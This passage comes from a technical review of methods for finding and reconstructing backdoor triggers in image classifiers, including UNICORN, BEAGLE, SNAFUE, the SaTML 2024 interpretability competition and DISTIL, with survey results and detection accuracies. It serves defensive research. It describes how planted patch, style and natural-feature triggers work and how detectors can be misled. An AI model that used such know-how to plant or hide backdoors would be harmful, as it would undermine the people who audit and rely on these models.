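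The reconstructions also differ from the attacker's triggers. Wang, Mei and colleagues compared the activations that the two produce, using a similarity score that equals 1 when the activations point in the same direction. The score was 0.88 for the patch and 0.72 for the 1977 filter. They explain that filter backdoors respond to more variants of the planted trigger than patch backdoors do.

The filter's score fell to 0.38 when the mask could cover only 1% of the transformed image, and to 0.59 when it could cover 20%. The search can't reproduce the filter if the limits are too tight, and it finds a different trigger that also works if they are too loose. Loosening the disentanglement limit from 0.5 to 10 also lowered the score, from 0.72 to 0.47.

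Removing the disentanglement constraint reduced the average success rate of the reconstructions from 94.3% to 64.6%. The rate probably fell because UNICORN, without the constraint, finds changes that work on the few clean images used in the search but fail on other images, which Wang, Mei and colleagues likely used to measure success. On the search images themselves, removing a constraint should make it easier to fool the network.

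Both the constraint and the learned transformation are necessary. When Wang, Mei and colleagues added the disentanglement constraint to Neural Cleanse, its detection accuracy on the 1977 filter rose only from 52.5% to 55.0%. A mask and a pattern can't express a filter, even if the constraint steers the search away from false triggers. The researchers don't report how many clean networks UNICORN would flag without the constraint, which would most directly test whether the constraint prevents false alarms.

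### BTI-DBF: finding the normal features first

FeatureRE and UNICORN look for the backdoor's features without any triggered images to identify them. BTI-DBF (2024) starts with the features that support normal classification, because the clean images already contain those. It learns a mask $m$ over the activations of one layer. The network should still classify clean images correctly using only the activations inside the mask, and do badly using only those outside it.

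BTI-DBF then trains a generator $G$ that takes a clean image and returns an altered one. If $h(x)$ stands for the activations of image $x$, the generator minimises

$$\lVert m \odot (h(G(x)) - h(x)) \rVert \;-\; \lVert (1-m) \odot (h(G(x)) - h(x)) \rVert$$

while keeping the altered image close to the original. The first term penalises changes to the normal features, and the second rewards changes to the rest. Suppose one altered image changes the normal features by 1 and the others by 6, while a second changes them by 4 and 6. The first has a loss of −5 and the second a loss of −2, so the generator prefers the first.

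The objective contains no target class, so BTI-DBF needs only one search, while most inversion methods need one per class. If the network has a backdoor, it should assign most of the altered images to the same class, which reveals the target.

Protecting the normal features stops the generator from drawing the target class, because turning a stop sign into a speed-limit sign would change the features that the network uses to recognise signs. But a clean network also has features that matter little for normal classification, and the second term rewards pushing them as far as possible. Pushing them that far could change the prediction even without a backdoor.

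Style triggers may cause the opposite problem. A sepia filter changes colours that the network uses for normal classification, so the first term penalises the attacker's trigger. The generator may then find a different change that activates the same backdoor, which would not reveal that the attacker used a sepia tint.

### BEAGLE: separating a captured trigger from the picture

BEAGLE is designed for a defender who has already caught an attack. Cheng and colleagues assume the defender has ten captured images with the trigger and 100 clean images for each backdoored network. The defender also knows the captured images' true classes and the target class. BEAGLE splits each captured image into a clean image and a trigger, then uses the results to search other networks for backdoors of the same type.

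Neither part is known at the start, so BEAGLE improves them together:

1. It removes its current estimate of the trigger from the captured image, which leaves a rough version of the clean picture.
2. A GAN redraws this version as a natural-looking picture.
3. BEAGLE compares the redrawn picture with the captured image to get a better estimate of the trigger.
4. It puts this trigger back on the redrawn picture and also applies it to other clean images.

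After the last step, the network should assign all the triggered images to the target class and the redrawn picture to its true class. Adding the trigger to the redrawn picture should also give an image that matches the captured one. For a patch or a blended pattern, removing the trigger is simple arithmetic. If a captured pixel is 0.62, the trigger is 0.9 and the mask is 0.3, the clean pixel was (0.62 − 0.3 × 0.9)/0.7 = 0.5.

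A style has no such simple inverse. BEAGLE first adjusts the captured image so that its pixel values have the same mean and spread as those of clean images. It then removes the rest of the style with StyleGAN, a GAN that other researchers had already trained on real images. StyleGAN rebuilds the clean picture and doesn't generate the trigger. Unlike the generators in DeepInspect and GangSweep, it was trained against a real discriminator to produce natural-looking images.

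To represent a style trigger, BEAGLE computes each new pixel value from the old values in a 3×3 neighbourhood:

$$x'_{i,j,k} = \sum_{p=-1}^{1}\sum_{q=-1}^{1} w^{(i,j,k)}_{p,q}\; x_{i+p,\,j+q,\,k} + b_{i,j,k}$$

Each position $(i,j)$ and colour channel $k$ has its own nine weights and one constant, so a 32×32-pixel colour image needs 30,720 numbers. Another penalty keeps the weights of neighbouring pixels similar. For the Nashville filter, all positions can use the same weights, and only the central weight of the nine has to be nonzero.

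The formula can use neighbouring pixels, unlike a pure colour filter, but it doesn't mix colour channels, so it can only approximate the black-and-white Gotham filter. The approximation still activated the backdoor on 97% of CIFAR-10 images.

BEAGLE's recovered triggers worked on 96% of images, averaged over ten attacks and several datasets. Februus, an earlier method that cuts out the most influential part of an image and uses a GAN to fill the hole, reached 45%. The network also classified all of BEAGLE's rebuilt pictures correctly, compared with 38% of those from Februus. That perfect score is weak evidence of quality, because correct classification is one of the things BEAGLE optimises.

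Similarity to the original images is a better test. On CIFAR-10, the rebuilt clean images had an SSIM of 0.97 for a patch trigger, 0.91 for Gotham and 0.74 for a generated style. The generated style was the hardest of the ten triggers to remove, although the recovered trigger still worked on 92% of images.

### Using captured triggers to guide a search

For each type of trigger, BEAGLE calculates the mean and spread of the recovered examples' parameters, then adds a penalty to an existing search whenever a parameter leaves the usual range. For example, Cheng and colleagues found that the polygon triggers recovered from 20 TrojAI networks averaged 1,317 pixels in size, so their search penalises masks smaller than 1,033 or larger than 1,600 pixels.

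They argue that such guidance is necessary because the gradient often leads from a clean image towards ordinary features of the target class and misses the smaller region where triggered images lie. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* suggests that gradient searches still often succeed because the output of a backdoored network tends to change slowly around triggered images, which would make the region easier to find.

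BEAGLE therefore guards against false triggers by constraining triggers to resemble known attacks. Cheng and colleagues tested this by adding the learned penalties and the flexible formula to ABS. For each attack, they learned the penalties from five backdoored networks, then scanned 30 other backdoored networks and 30 clean ones, all trained on CIFAR-10. The first number in each cell is for the original ABS, and the second is for ABS with BEAGLE.

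| Trigger | Backdoored networks found | Average success of reconstructed triggers on clean networks |
|---|---|---|
| Generated style | 6 / 25 of 30 | 30% / 79% |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 5 / 27 of 30 | 20% / 80% |
| Invisible change made by a network | 1 / 27 of 30 | 18% / 74% |

BEAGLE found far more backdoors, but its reconstructed "triggers" also worked on most images in clean networks. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the new formula's flexibility, which tends to produce adversarial perturbations. ABS flags a network only when the reconstruction works on at least 88% of images, which limited false alarms to one across the three tests.

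However, the margin between clean networks and the cutoff is small. For generated styles, clean networks average 79% with a spread of seven percentage points, so the cutoff is only about 1.3 times this spread above the average. The original ABS left a much wider margin but missed most of the backdoors.

Cheng and colleagues tested whether an attacker could mislead BEAGLE by submitting ordinary adversarial images from a clean network as if they were captured attacks. From ten such images, BEAGLE extracted a "trigger" that worked on 69.7% of other pictures, but the search based on it flagged none of ten clean networks.

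Relying on known attacks limits what BEAGLE can find. When Cheng and colleagues used a search based on filter triggers to look for warping triggers, it classified 53% of networks correctly, compared with 93% for a search based on warping. Leaving one of the five TrojAI filters out of the examples reduced accuracy less, from 93% to 87%.

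## Testing whether people can recognise the reconstructed trigger

UNICORN's reconstruction of a photo filter moved 96.5% of test images into the target class. That figure doesn't measure whether people would recognise the reconstruction as a photo filter. Casper and colleagues measured recognition directly by showing people reconstructed triggers and asking what they resembled.

They used the ResNet50 in which they had planted twelve backdoors. Four of these have style triggers, taken from pictures of a jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans and wood grain. All four work on at least 82% of images, so if a reconstruction fails to reveal the style, a weak backdoor cannot be the reason.

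### The survey

Casper and colleagues used nine methods to synthesise images for each trigger. They gave every method the target class. If a trigger worked on only one source class, they also gave photographs of that class to the methods that build on photographs. Each method made 100 images per trigger, and they kept the ten with the best loss.

They then ran ten surveys of 100 people each, one for each of the nine methods and one that showed the images from all nine. Nobody took more than one survey, so no participant could learn an answer from another method's images. For each trigger, participants chose which of eight options the images resembled, so a random guess would be right 12.5% of the time. Each survey also contained one question with an obvious answer, and the experimenters discarded the responses of anyone who got it wrong.

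The wrong options were similar to the trigger in colour or meaning. The options were pictures for patch and style triggers and words for natural-feature triggers. Scores for the three types are not strictly comparable, because matching a reddish blob to the word "apple" is a different task from picking one of eight similar pictures.

A real investigation is harder than this survey because a defender has no list of eight candidates that includes the right one and, on ImageNet, has 1,000 possible target classes to check.

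### Starting from a GAN trained on photographs

Two of the methods generate their triggers with BigGAN, a generator trained on real photographs against a discriminator, and a third uses the output of those two. The generators in DeepInspect, MESA and GangSweep learn only from the suspect classifier.

RFLA-Perturb (RFLA stands for robust feature-level adversary) leaves BigGAN's weights alone and changes its activations. A generator builds an image in stages. If $a$ stands for its activations partway through and $B$ for the remaining layers, its normal output is $B(a)$. RFLA-Perturb adds a change $\delta$ to the activations, uses $B(a+\delta)$ as a patch, and searches for the $\delta$ that minimises

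$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\tau}\Big[L\big(f(x \oplus \tau(B(a+\delta))),\, t\big)\Big] + R$$

Here $\tau$ is a random transformation such as resizing, $\oplus$ pastes the patch at a random place in the photograph $x$, $t$ is the target class, and $R$ is a regularisation penalty.

A colour patch of 64×64 pixels has 12,288 numbers, and a search that adjusts them one by one can easily end in static that fools the network. When the search adjusts $\delta$ instead, BigGAN's last layers still turn the activations into pixels. Those layers have learned to draw fur, edges and surfaces, so the result is more likely to look like something recognisable. Pasting the patch at random sizes and positions also helps, because noise that works only at one exact scale fails on most of the copies.

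The original method used a discriminator and an extra classifier to keep the patches realistic. In later experiments, Casper and colleagues left both out. They also let the search change the generator's input as well as its activations, which improved the patches.

RFLA-Gen minimises the same kind of loss by fine-tuning BigGAN's weights $\phi$:

$$\min_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_{x,z,\tau}\Big[L\big(f(x \oplus \tau(G_\phi(z))),\, t\big)\Big] + R$$

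Each list of random numbers $z$ then gives another candidate patch. For the same trigger, RFLA-Gen's patches look different from RFLA-Perturb's, even though both methods start from similar generators.

### SNAFUE: replacing synthetic patches with photographs

A synthetic patch may look like a fork and yet fool the network through some fine pattern that people don't notice. Its appearance would then mislead the defender. SNAFUE, short for "search for natural adversarial features using embeddings", avoids this by looking for real pictures that affect the network in the same way as the synthetic patches:

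1. Make ten synthetic patches with RFLA-Perturb.
2. Run them and a large collection of natural pictures through the suspect network, and record the activations of the second-to-last layer.
3. Find the 300 natural pictures whose activations are most similar to those of any synthetic patch. Leave out pictures for which the network already ranks the target class among its top ten guesses.
4. Paste each of the 300 into 50 photographs, and keep the ten that raise the probability of the target class most.

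The comparison in the third step gives more weight to activations that are similar across the synthetic patches. For each activation, SNAFUE divides the standard deviation across the patches by the mean. The weight is 1 minus this ratio, or 0 if the ratio exceeds 1. For example, an activation with the values 4, 5 and 6 for three patches has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, so its weight is 0.8. An activation with the values 0, 0 and 9 has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 5.2, so its weight is 0. The comparison also gives more weight to patches that fool the network more.

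SNAFUE has to leave out pictures of the target class because they would otherwise fill the results. The filter isn't perfect. When Casper and colleagues searched for patches that make the network classify a hippopotamus as an Indian elephant, SNAFUE returned pictures of African elephants.

They also measured how often natural patches fool a ResNet-18, drawing the patches from 265,457 pictures. For each of 5,000 pairs of classes that the network already tended to confuse, they took the best natural patch, and 963 of these worked on at least half of the source images. They then tried to turn clothing into traffic-related objects such as fire engines and street signs. Only one of 1,000 natural patches worked on at least half of the images, although the synthetic patches usually did. The experimenters had chosen the target classes of the twelve backdoors at random, so most of those attacks also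 connect unrelated classes. A natural picture that reliably makes the network confuse unrelated classes is therefore better evidence of a backdoor than a synthetic patch with the same success rate.

SNAFUE can only find images that are in its collection, and it sometimes misses those too. When Casper and colleagues added the four planted patches to the collection, only two appeared among the top ten results for their backdoors. Each of the other two was either too unlike the synthetic patches in feature space or less effective than other images in the final test.

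### Searching pixels and neurons directly

Adversarial Patch adjusts a patch's pixels without using a generator. It pastes the patch into different photographs at random positions, as RFLA-Perturb does, and penalises differences between neighbouring pixels.

Feature visualisation searches, without using photographs, for a complete picture that activates a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. Casper and colleagues tried four versions. The two "target" versions maximise the output neuron of the target class. The two "inner" versions use ten neurons from the second-to-last layer. The experimenters chose these by doubling each neuron's activation on ordinary images and picking the ten that raised the target class's score most. In each pair, one version describes the picture as a sum of waves (Fourier) and the other draws it with a small network (CPPN).

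The ninth method is TABOR, which adds penalties to the patch search of Neural Cleanse.

### What people recognised

The table shows the share of participants who chose the right option. The first three columns of percentages are averages over the four triggers of each type.

| Method | Output | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | Local change, or whole image for styles | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
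| Inner Fourier | Complete picture | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| Target Fourier | Complete picture | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| Inner CPPN | Complete picture | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| Target CPPN | Complete picture | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Adversarial Patch | Patch | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| RFLA-Perturb | Patch | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| RFLA-Gen | Patch | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | Patch from a photograph | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
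| All nine together | Everything above | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

The best single method, RFLA-Perturb, reached 47%. Showing people the images from all nine methods at once reached 49%, the result later methods had to beat, but Casper and colleagues note that the difference is not statistically significant.

Adversarial Patch and RFLA-Perturb both optimise one patch at a time and differ mainly in whether a generator draws it, so comparing them gives some idea of what the GAN contributes. For planted patches, their scores are nearly equal, at 48% and 51%. For natural features, the score is 80% with the generator and 25% without it. A generator trained on photographs seems to help when the trigger is something that occurs in photographs. The GangSweep experiments included no such comparison.

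The methods are more erratic than their averages suggest. With RFLA-Perturb, 98% of participants recognised the fork, compared with 1% with RFLA-Gen. The table below gives the most successful method for each trigger.

| Trigger | Target class | Attack success rate | Best single method | All nine together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | Bullfrog | 95.8% | 97% (Target CPPN) | 70% |
| Clownfish | Albatross | 93.3% | 93% (RFLA-Perturb) | 73% |
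| Green star | Orangutan | 98.0% | 73% (Target CPPN) | 55% |
| Strawberry | Goose | 92.0% | 69% (RFLA-Gen) | 35% |
| Jaguar style | Vizsla (a dog) | 98.1% | 35% (Target Fourier) | 12% |
| Elephant-skin style | Ice cream | 100% | 43% (RFLA-Gen) | 4% |
| Jellybean style | Ruler | 96.0% | 45% (TABOR) | 7% |
| Wood-grain style | Capuchin (a monkey) | 82.0% | 26% (RFLA-Perturb) | 7% |
| Fork | Cicada | 30.8% | 98% (RFLA-Perturb) | 88% |
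| Apple | Bucket | 38.7% | 97% (SNAFUE) | 94% |
| Sandwich | Mobile phone | 37.2% | 100% (RFLA-Gen) | 96% |
| Donut | Spoonbill | 42.8% | 86% (RFLA-Gen) | 45% |

For every patch and every natural feature, at least one method helped more than two thirds of participants recognise the trigger. However, a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which method is showing it. The practical alternative is to show the images from every method together, but this hides the useful images among misleading ones, and recognition of the strawberry fell from 69% to 35%.

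The strength of a backdoor is also a poor predictor of how recognisable its trigger is. People recognised the natural-feature triggers best, although these triggers had the weakest backdoors.

### Reading the scores for style triggers

A few of the style scores look fairly good. With TABOR's images, 45% of participants chose jellybeans, the correct answer, which is more than three times the rate for random guessing. But Casper and colleagues describe these images as essentially noise, and suspect that people who had to choose something picked the option whose colours or texture came closest to it, which happened to be jellybeans.

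The other scores support this suspicion. If 100 people guess at random among eight options, between 6 and 19 of them should be right about 95% of the time. Of the 36 style scores (nine methods with four triggers each), only ten fall in this range, while 12 are higher and 14 are lower. Nobody chose jellybeans after seeing the images from RFLA-Gen, which would happen by chance about once in 600,000 surveys. Participants evidently agreed about what the images resembled, but the answers they agreed on were wrong at least as often as they were right. The average of all 36 scores is 14%, close to the 12.5% expected from guessing.

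So 12.5% is not a safe baseline for any single trigger. A better baseline would be how often people choose that trigger when asked the same question about images made by running the same method on a clean network with the same target class. If 40% of people still chose jellybeans, the images would contain no information about the backdoor.

Casper and colleagues also tried replacing the participants with CLIP, a network that matches images with text. CLIP did worse than the participants, and the methods ranked differently. Its average confidence in the right answer was highest for Target Fourier, at 21%, and lowest for RFLA-Perturb, at 6%, although RFLA-Perturb had helped people most. CLIP dates from 2021, so a current model might do better, but researchers would have to check that model's answers against people's before using it to judge new methods.

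Saliency tools are unlikely to do better on style triggers. Only one of them, occlusion, consistently beat a simple edge detector at marking patch triggers. Occlusion covers one part of the picture at a time and measures how the output changes, but a style would remain in the rest of the picture whichever part it covers.

### The 2024 competition

The same group turned the benchmark into a competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. According to *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition*, style triggers had been the hardest to discover, and methods suited to them would be especially welcome. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* lists a main prize of $4,000 for beating the 49% record. Entrants had until March 2024 to submit ten images or captions for each of the twelve triggers, along with their code, and the organisers surveyed 100 new people about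 each successful entry.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes four entries. RFLA-Gen2, from a team at the South Korean university UNIST, came first and set a new record. FEUD came second, TextCAVs third and Prototype Generation fourth.

RFLA-Gen2 fine-tunes BigGAN as RFLA-Gen does, but adds a penalty if the patch resembles the target class. It also compares the suspect network with a clean one to find which classes have become confused with the target. For example, if an attacker has taught a network to call anything with a fork in it a cicada, the network may also begin to confuse cicadas with other fork-like things, such as spatulas, though nobody poisoned those images. For natural-feature triggers, the team checked whether the network assigned a generated patch to one of the confused classes. They chose the final patches from several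 training runs, partly by how well each patch worked.

It is unclear how much of the record is due to this comparison. UNIST (2024) credits the team's careful adjustment of hyperparameters, the settings that control training. The organisers had already published the twelve triggers, so any entrant could have adjusted settings until the reconstructed fork resembled the published one. A defender facing an unknown trigger would have nothing to compare the reconstruction with.

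FEUD, by a team at Carnegie Mellon University, first optimises a patch at the pixel level, with a penalty for resembling the target class. Moore and Shriver, who wrote its code, supply five typical pictures of that class for the penalty. A captioning program based on CLIP then describes the patch, and finally a diffusion model redraws the patch to fit the caption. The organisers found FEUD's images the most realistic of all the entries. However, a realistic image may not show the actual trigger, because the diffusion model will also draw a convincing picture from a wrong caption. The caption for the apple trigger, for instance, described someone holding a blue and green object.

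Prototype Generation is a form of feature visualisation that adjusts pixels directly and places few restrictions on the image. Its inventors, Tagade and Rumbelow, wanted to avoid images that look sensible but don't reflect what the network has learned. They reward variety among the images in the hope that one will show the trigger. Maximising the target class's score had tended to produce the class's ordinary features and hide subtler ones, so they switched to an objective based on cosine similarity, but the ordinary features still appeared.

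### Describing a trigger in words

TextCAVs, by Angus Nicolson, doesn't synthesise an image. It measures how sensitive the network is to a concept given as a word. CLIP turns the word into a list of numbers, and an additional layer, trained for the purpose, converts this list into a direction $v$ in the suspect network's feature space. The sensitivity of class $t$ to the concept is then

$$S = \nabla_a f_t(a) \cdot v$$

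where $a$ holds the activations for an image and $f_t$ is the score for the class. A high value means that moving the activations in the direction of the concept raises the score.

A backdoored network is also sensitive to ordinary features of the target class, so TextCAVs subtracts the sensitivity of a clean network. For example, in a three-dimensional feature space, "fork" might be the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) and "wing" the direction (0, −1, 0). If the gradient for "cicada" is (0.5, −0.2, 1.0) in the backdoored network, the sensitivity is 1.10 to "fork" and 0.2 to "wing". If the gradient is (0.1, −0.2, 0.1) in the clean network, the sensitivities are 0.14 and 0.2. The difference is 0.96 for "fork" and zero for "wing", so only "fork" looks suspicious.

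For the competition, Nicolson asked a language model for words similar to each ImageNet class and submitted the five with the largest difference. The method is quick enough for a person to try more words as they think of them, but it can't find a concept that isn't on the list.

### Guessing four secret triggers

A second challenge was closer to a real investigation. The organisers had planted four more natural-feature triggers in the network without publishing them, and entrants could use any means to find them but had no options to choose from. All five entrants used the methods described above, and the table shows their guesses.

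| Target class | Attack success rate | Trigger | SNAFUE | Prototype Generation | FEUD | TextCAVs | RFLA-Gen2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn mower | 24.2% | Spoon | Spoon | Spoon | Spoon | Spoon | Wooden spoon |
| Drum | 32.2% | Carrot | Barrel | Carrot | Basket | Carrot | Carrot |
| Coho salmon | 17.6% | Chair | White dog | Chair | Chair | Chair | Chair |
| Punching bag | 40.0% | Potted plant | Boxing gloves | Christmas tree | Potted plant | Potted plant | Flowerpot |

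TextCAVs and RFLA-Gen2 identified all four triggers. This is the benchmark's best evidence that such methods can reveal an unknown trigger, because the entrants could not tune their searches to triggers they didn't know, and three of the four backdoors worked on less than a third of images. The entrants did know, though, that they were looking for ordinary objects.

Both successful entries compared the suspect network with a clean one, and the other three did not. Some of the wrong guesses may reflect ordinary associations, since boxing gloves go with punching bags and a barrel looks like a drum. A clean network probably has the same associations, so subtracting its responses would remove them. Five entries are too few to prove that the comparison explains the two successes.

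The comparison was also unusually easy because Casper and colleagues planted the backdoors by fine-tuning a ResNet50 for only two passes through ImageNet, and clean ResNet50 networks for ImageNet are publicly available. A company that downloads a classifier for its own product line may find no clean counterpart. Isolate Trigger also requires a clean counterpart.

### Why did the style triggers go unrecognised?

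The secret triggers were all natural features, so the second challenge did not test whether people can recognise styles. In the main competition, people again failed to recognise the style triggers. Casper and colleagues offer two explanations in the competition report, and both may be true. Current techniques may be unable to bring out a style, or the styles may be too hard for survey participants to interpret.

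The results so far mostly support the explanation that the techniques fail. Six of the methods in the benchmark and the competition (Adversarial Patch, RFLA-Perturb, RFLA-Gen, RFLA-Gen2, SNAFUE and FEUD) output only a patch, which can't show a change to the whole image. At best, a patch could show a sample of the texture, and the search would find that sample only if the network responded to it. FEUD's default patch is 64×64 pixels, or about 8% of a 224×224-pixel photograph, while the style covered the whole of each poisoned image.

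The remaining methods don't have this limitation, but they also failed. TABOR could change the whole image but returned noise. Feature visualisation and Prototype Generation produce complete images, but nothing in their objectives favours the trigger over the ordinary features of the target class. TextCAVs could in principle name a texture, but its list consisted of words similar to ImageNet classes, which are mostly objects.

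FEUD's captions suggest what the searches found instead. For the jaguar style, the caption that Moore and Shriver publish describes a dog standing in grass, and the target class is a breed of dog. For elephant skin, it describes a plate of food with bananas, and the target is ice cream. For wood grain, it mentions birds on a tree branch, which is closer to the surroundings of the target, a monkey, than to a plank. Only the caption for jellybeans, a dog in a basket with a cake, has no obvious connection with its target, a ruler. So in three of the four cases the search may have drifted towards the target class, despite the penalty meant to prevent this. Captions are an imperfect record of a blurry patch, but they don't depend on the survey participants, and none of these four identifies the style.

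The argument that the participants were at fault is much weaker. Neither the benchmark nor the competition report describes a test in which people saw the real style, but participants would very probably match a good reproduction of wood grain to a picture of wood grain. Similar-looking options might make elephant skin harder to match.

A third possibility is that the network may have learned a broader trigger than the one the attacker used. If it responds to any greyish, wrinkled surface, or just to a certain distribution of colours, a search could accurately reconstruct what it responds to without producing anything that resembles elephant skin. The MESA and UNICORN papers both report this kind of generalisation.

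### An experiment to separate the explanations

Two quick checks need no participants. One is to paste 64×64-pixel pieces of each style picture into clean photographs and measure how often the network outputs the target class. If it rarely does, no patch method could have found the style this way. The other is to give the network the style picture alone. If a picture of elephant skin makes the network output "ice cream", a recognisable solution existed and feature visualisation failed to find it.

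The main experiment would start by measuring how well people recognise the trigger under ideal conditions. One group of 100 would see ten photographs restyled with the real trigger and answer the usual question with eight options. A score near 12.5%, the rate expected from guessing, would mean that the limit is people's ability to recognise the trigger, since no reconstruction could be better than the original. A score of 90% would show that people can recognise the trigger when it is reproduced exactly.

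The experimenter would show further groups the same photographs with weaker and weaker restyling, by lowering the weight of the style loss. The difference between each image's Gram matrices and those of the style picture measures how much of the style is left. Plotting recognition against this difference would show how close a reconstruction must be for people to identify it.

The experimenter would then add the synthesis methods. For each reconstructed trigger, they would record the same Gram-matrix difference, the share of participants who recognise it, and its success rate in both the backdoored network and a clean one. Different patterns of results point to different causes:

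| Works in the backdoored network | Works in a clean network | Close to the real style | Recognised | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No | The search failed |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | The search found an ordinary weakness of the network |
| Yes | No | No | No | The network learned a broader trigger |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | People cannot interpret the style |

Another group should see images that the same methods produce from the clean network, to correct for people choosing the same option by chance. With 100 people per group, the standard error is at most five percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a score of 15% from one of 50%.

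The experiment is only worthwhile with methods that can produce a style. FeatureRE and UNICORN learn a change to the whole image, but the 2023 benchmark and the competition did not include them. Participants could see the same ten photographs before and after the learned change, which would make a tint or texture easier to spot than in a single synthetic picture.

A more direct approach is to have a GAN generate a candidate style image, apply that style to clean photographs with a style-transfer network, and adjust the GAN until the classifier assigns the restyled photographs to the target class. The search could then change only the style, leaving most of the content intact. Members of the winning UNIST team have since worked on a similar combination of GAN and style transfer. Yun, Jung and colleagues presented it in *Style Trigger Visualization via GAN and Style Transfer Networks for Robust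 AI* at a Korean data-mining conference in November 2024.

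## DISTIL: a diffusion model in place of the GAN

*DISTIL* (Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model to search for the trigger, whereas FEUD used one only to redraw a patch that another search had already found. The suspect classifier guides the diffusion model as it generates an image, and the finished image is the candidate trigger.

### How a diffusion model forms an image

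A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. Training takes real photographs and adds random noise in many small steps, until nothing of the picture remains. At step $t$, every pixel value shrinks slightly and receives some noise:

$$x_t = \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\; x_{t-1} + \sqrt{\beta_t}\;\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a random number from a standard normal distribution. With $\beta_t = 0.02$, a pixel value of 0.5 becomes 0.495 plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.14. A neural network learns to predict this noise. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. At each step, it computes the likely next image, $\mu_\theta$, then randomly samples an image near it, with $\Sigma_\theta$ setting the spread. A diffusion model takes dozens of steps, compared with a single pass for a GAN's generator, and gradients from another network can change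 the result at each step.

### Steering the image towards a trigger

DISTIL searches for one pair of classes at a time, for example with "stop" as the source and "speed limit" as the target. It changes the centre of each step to

$$\tilde{\mu} = \mu_\theta + \Sigma_\theta\, g + \lambda_1 \eta_t, \qquad g = \nabla\big[\log f_{\text{target}}(x_t) - \log f_{\text{source}}(x_t)\big]$$

The first term is the diffusion model's own next image. In the second, $f_{\text{target}}$ and $f_{\text{source}}$ are the classifier's probabilities for the target and source classes, and $g$ is the direction that makes the target more likely and the source less likely. If the classifier gives a partly denoised image a 2% probability of "speed limit" (the target) and a 60% probability of "stop" (the source), the difference between the logarithms is −3.4. Changing the image so that the probabilities become 10%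 and 40% raises the difference to −1.4.

The third term adds random noise $\eta_t$, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 for each pixel. An adversarial perturbation often depends on exact pixel values, so noise tends to make it ineffective. A planted trigger should still work, because the network learned it against many backgrounds.

Mirzaei and colleagues use GLIDE, a diffusion model from OpenAI trained on about 64 million images, and run it for 50 steps. DISTIL still works on pixels, because its formula passes $x_t$ directly to the classifier, although they describe the search as taking place in "latent space". The diffusion model restricts the search because it tends to produce images like its training photographs.

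DISTIL accepts a generated image if the classifier assigns it to the target class with a probability of at least 0.95, and otherwise tries again, up to five times. (The pseudo-code in the supplement to *DISTIL* uses 0.9.) The classifier is given the generated image alone, without a photograph behind it. If the target class is "speed limit", an ordinary picture of a speed-limit sign would pass, and a model trained on photographs and steered towards that class might well generate one. The formula does not penalise size or resemblance to the target class, so the next stage has to separate planted triggers from such pictures.

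### Scoring the trigger on real images

To test a candidate trigger $\delta$, DISTIL adds it to held-out images $x'$ of the source class and computes

$$\text{Score}(\delta) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[f_{\text{target}}(x'+\delta) - f_{\text{source}}(x'+\delta)\big]$$

If three stop signs with the trigger get "speed limit" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and "stop" probabilities of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5, the differences are 0.85, 0.7 and −0.1, and the score is their average, about 0.48. The network's score is the highest score over all pairs of classes. If that score exceeds a cutoff, DISTIL reports a backdoor and names the target class of the highest-scoring pair.

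Only the reconstruction in DISTIL is data-free, although the method's full name begins with "Data-free". The score needs real images of the source class, which a user who downloaded only the model may not have. DeepInspect avoids the need for real images by testing its triggers on inverted ones, and DISTIL could perhaps do the same, with some loss of accuracy.

Neural Cleanse compares each class with the others, which fails if most of them are targets. DISTIL avoids this problem by comparing the score with a fixed cutoff. In tests where every class was a target, it classified between 81.3% and 90.8% of networks correctly, depending on the attack. But because DISTIL takes the highest score, a clean network has many chances to exceed the cutoff, one for each pair of classes.

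### A shortcut through the pairs

Searching every pair is also slow. In the last TrojAI round that *DISTIL* covers, where classifiers had up to 130 classes, the full search took an average of 14.4 hours per model on one graphics card. The fast version tries only one source class for each target and took 0.2 hours.

For each target class, the fast version of DISTIL picks the source class whose average activations in the second-to-last layer are least similar to the target's. The idea is that a pattern able to move images between such different classes is probably a planted shortcut. Computing these averages normally takes images of every class, so this version seems to need data before the search begins.

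Mirzaei and colleagues say that the shortcut does not reduce accuracy, but in their own tests it reduced it by between 2.3 and 5.6 percentage points. The loss was smallest in round 4, where each trigger worked on a single source class, and 3.8 points in round 1, where triggers worked on all source classes. These results don't fit what one might expect, which is that the shortcut would mainly miss single-source triggers because the most dissimilar class will often be the wrong one.

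### Results on BackdoorBench

BackdoorBench is a public collection of attacks and defences that lets researchers compare methods under the same conditions. It originally had only one clean network per architecture, so Mirzaei and colleagues added 100 clean ones. If these were trained differently from the backdoored networks, a detector might respond to that difference as well as to the backdoor.

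The table shows detection accuracy on CIFAR-10 for seven of the eleven attacks. UNICORN learns a transformation of the image, and BTI-DBF protects the features the network normally uses. TRODO makes small adversarial changes to unrelated images and checks how readily the network classifies them as members of its classes, without reconstructing a trigger.

| Attack | What it does | Neural Cleanse | UNICORN | BTI-DBF | TRODO | DISTIL |
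|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Puts a patch on the image | 76.4% | 82.9% | 84.0% | 86.2% | 94.9% |
| Blended | Mixes a faint pattern into the whole image | 65.2% | 78.2% | 85.7% | 85.0% | 93.4% |
| SIG | Adds a wave pattern and keeps the true labels | 52.0% | 65.6% | 81.9% | 84.8% | 92.8% |
| BPP | Reduces the number of colour levels | 62.5% | 75.4% | 76.4% | 83.9% | 88.7% |
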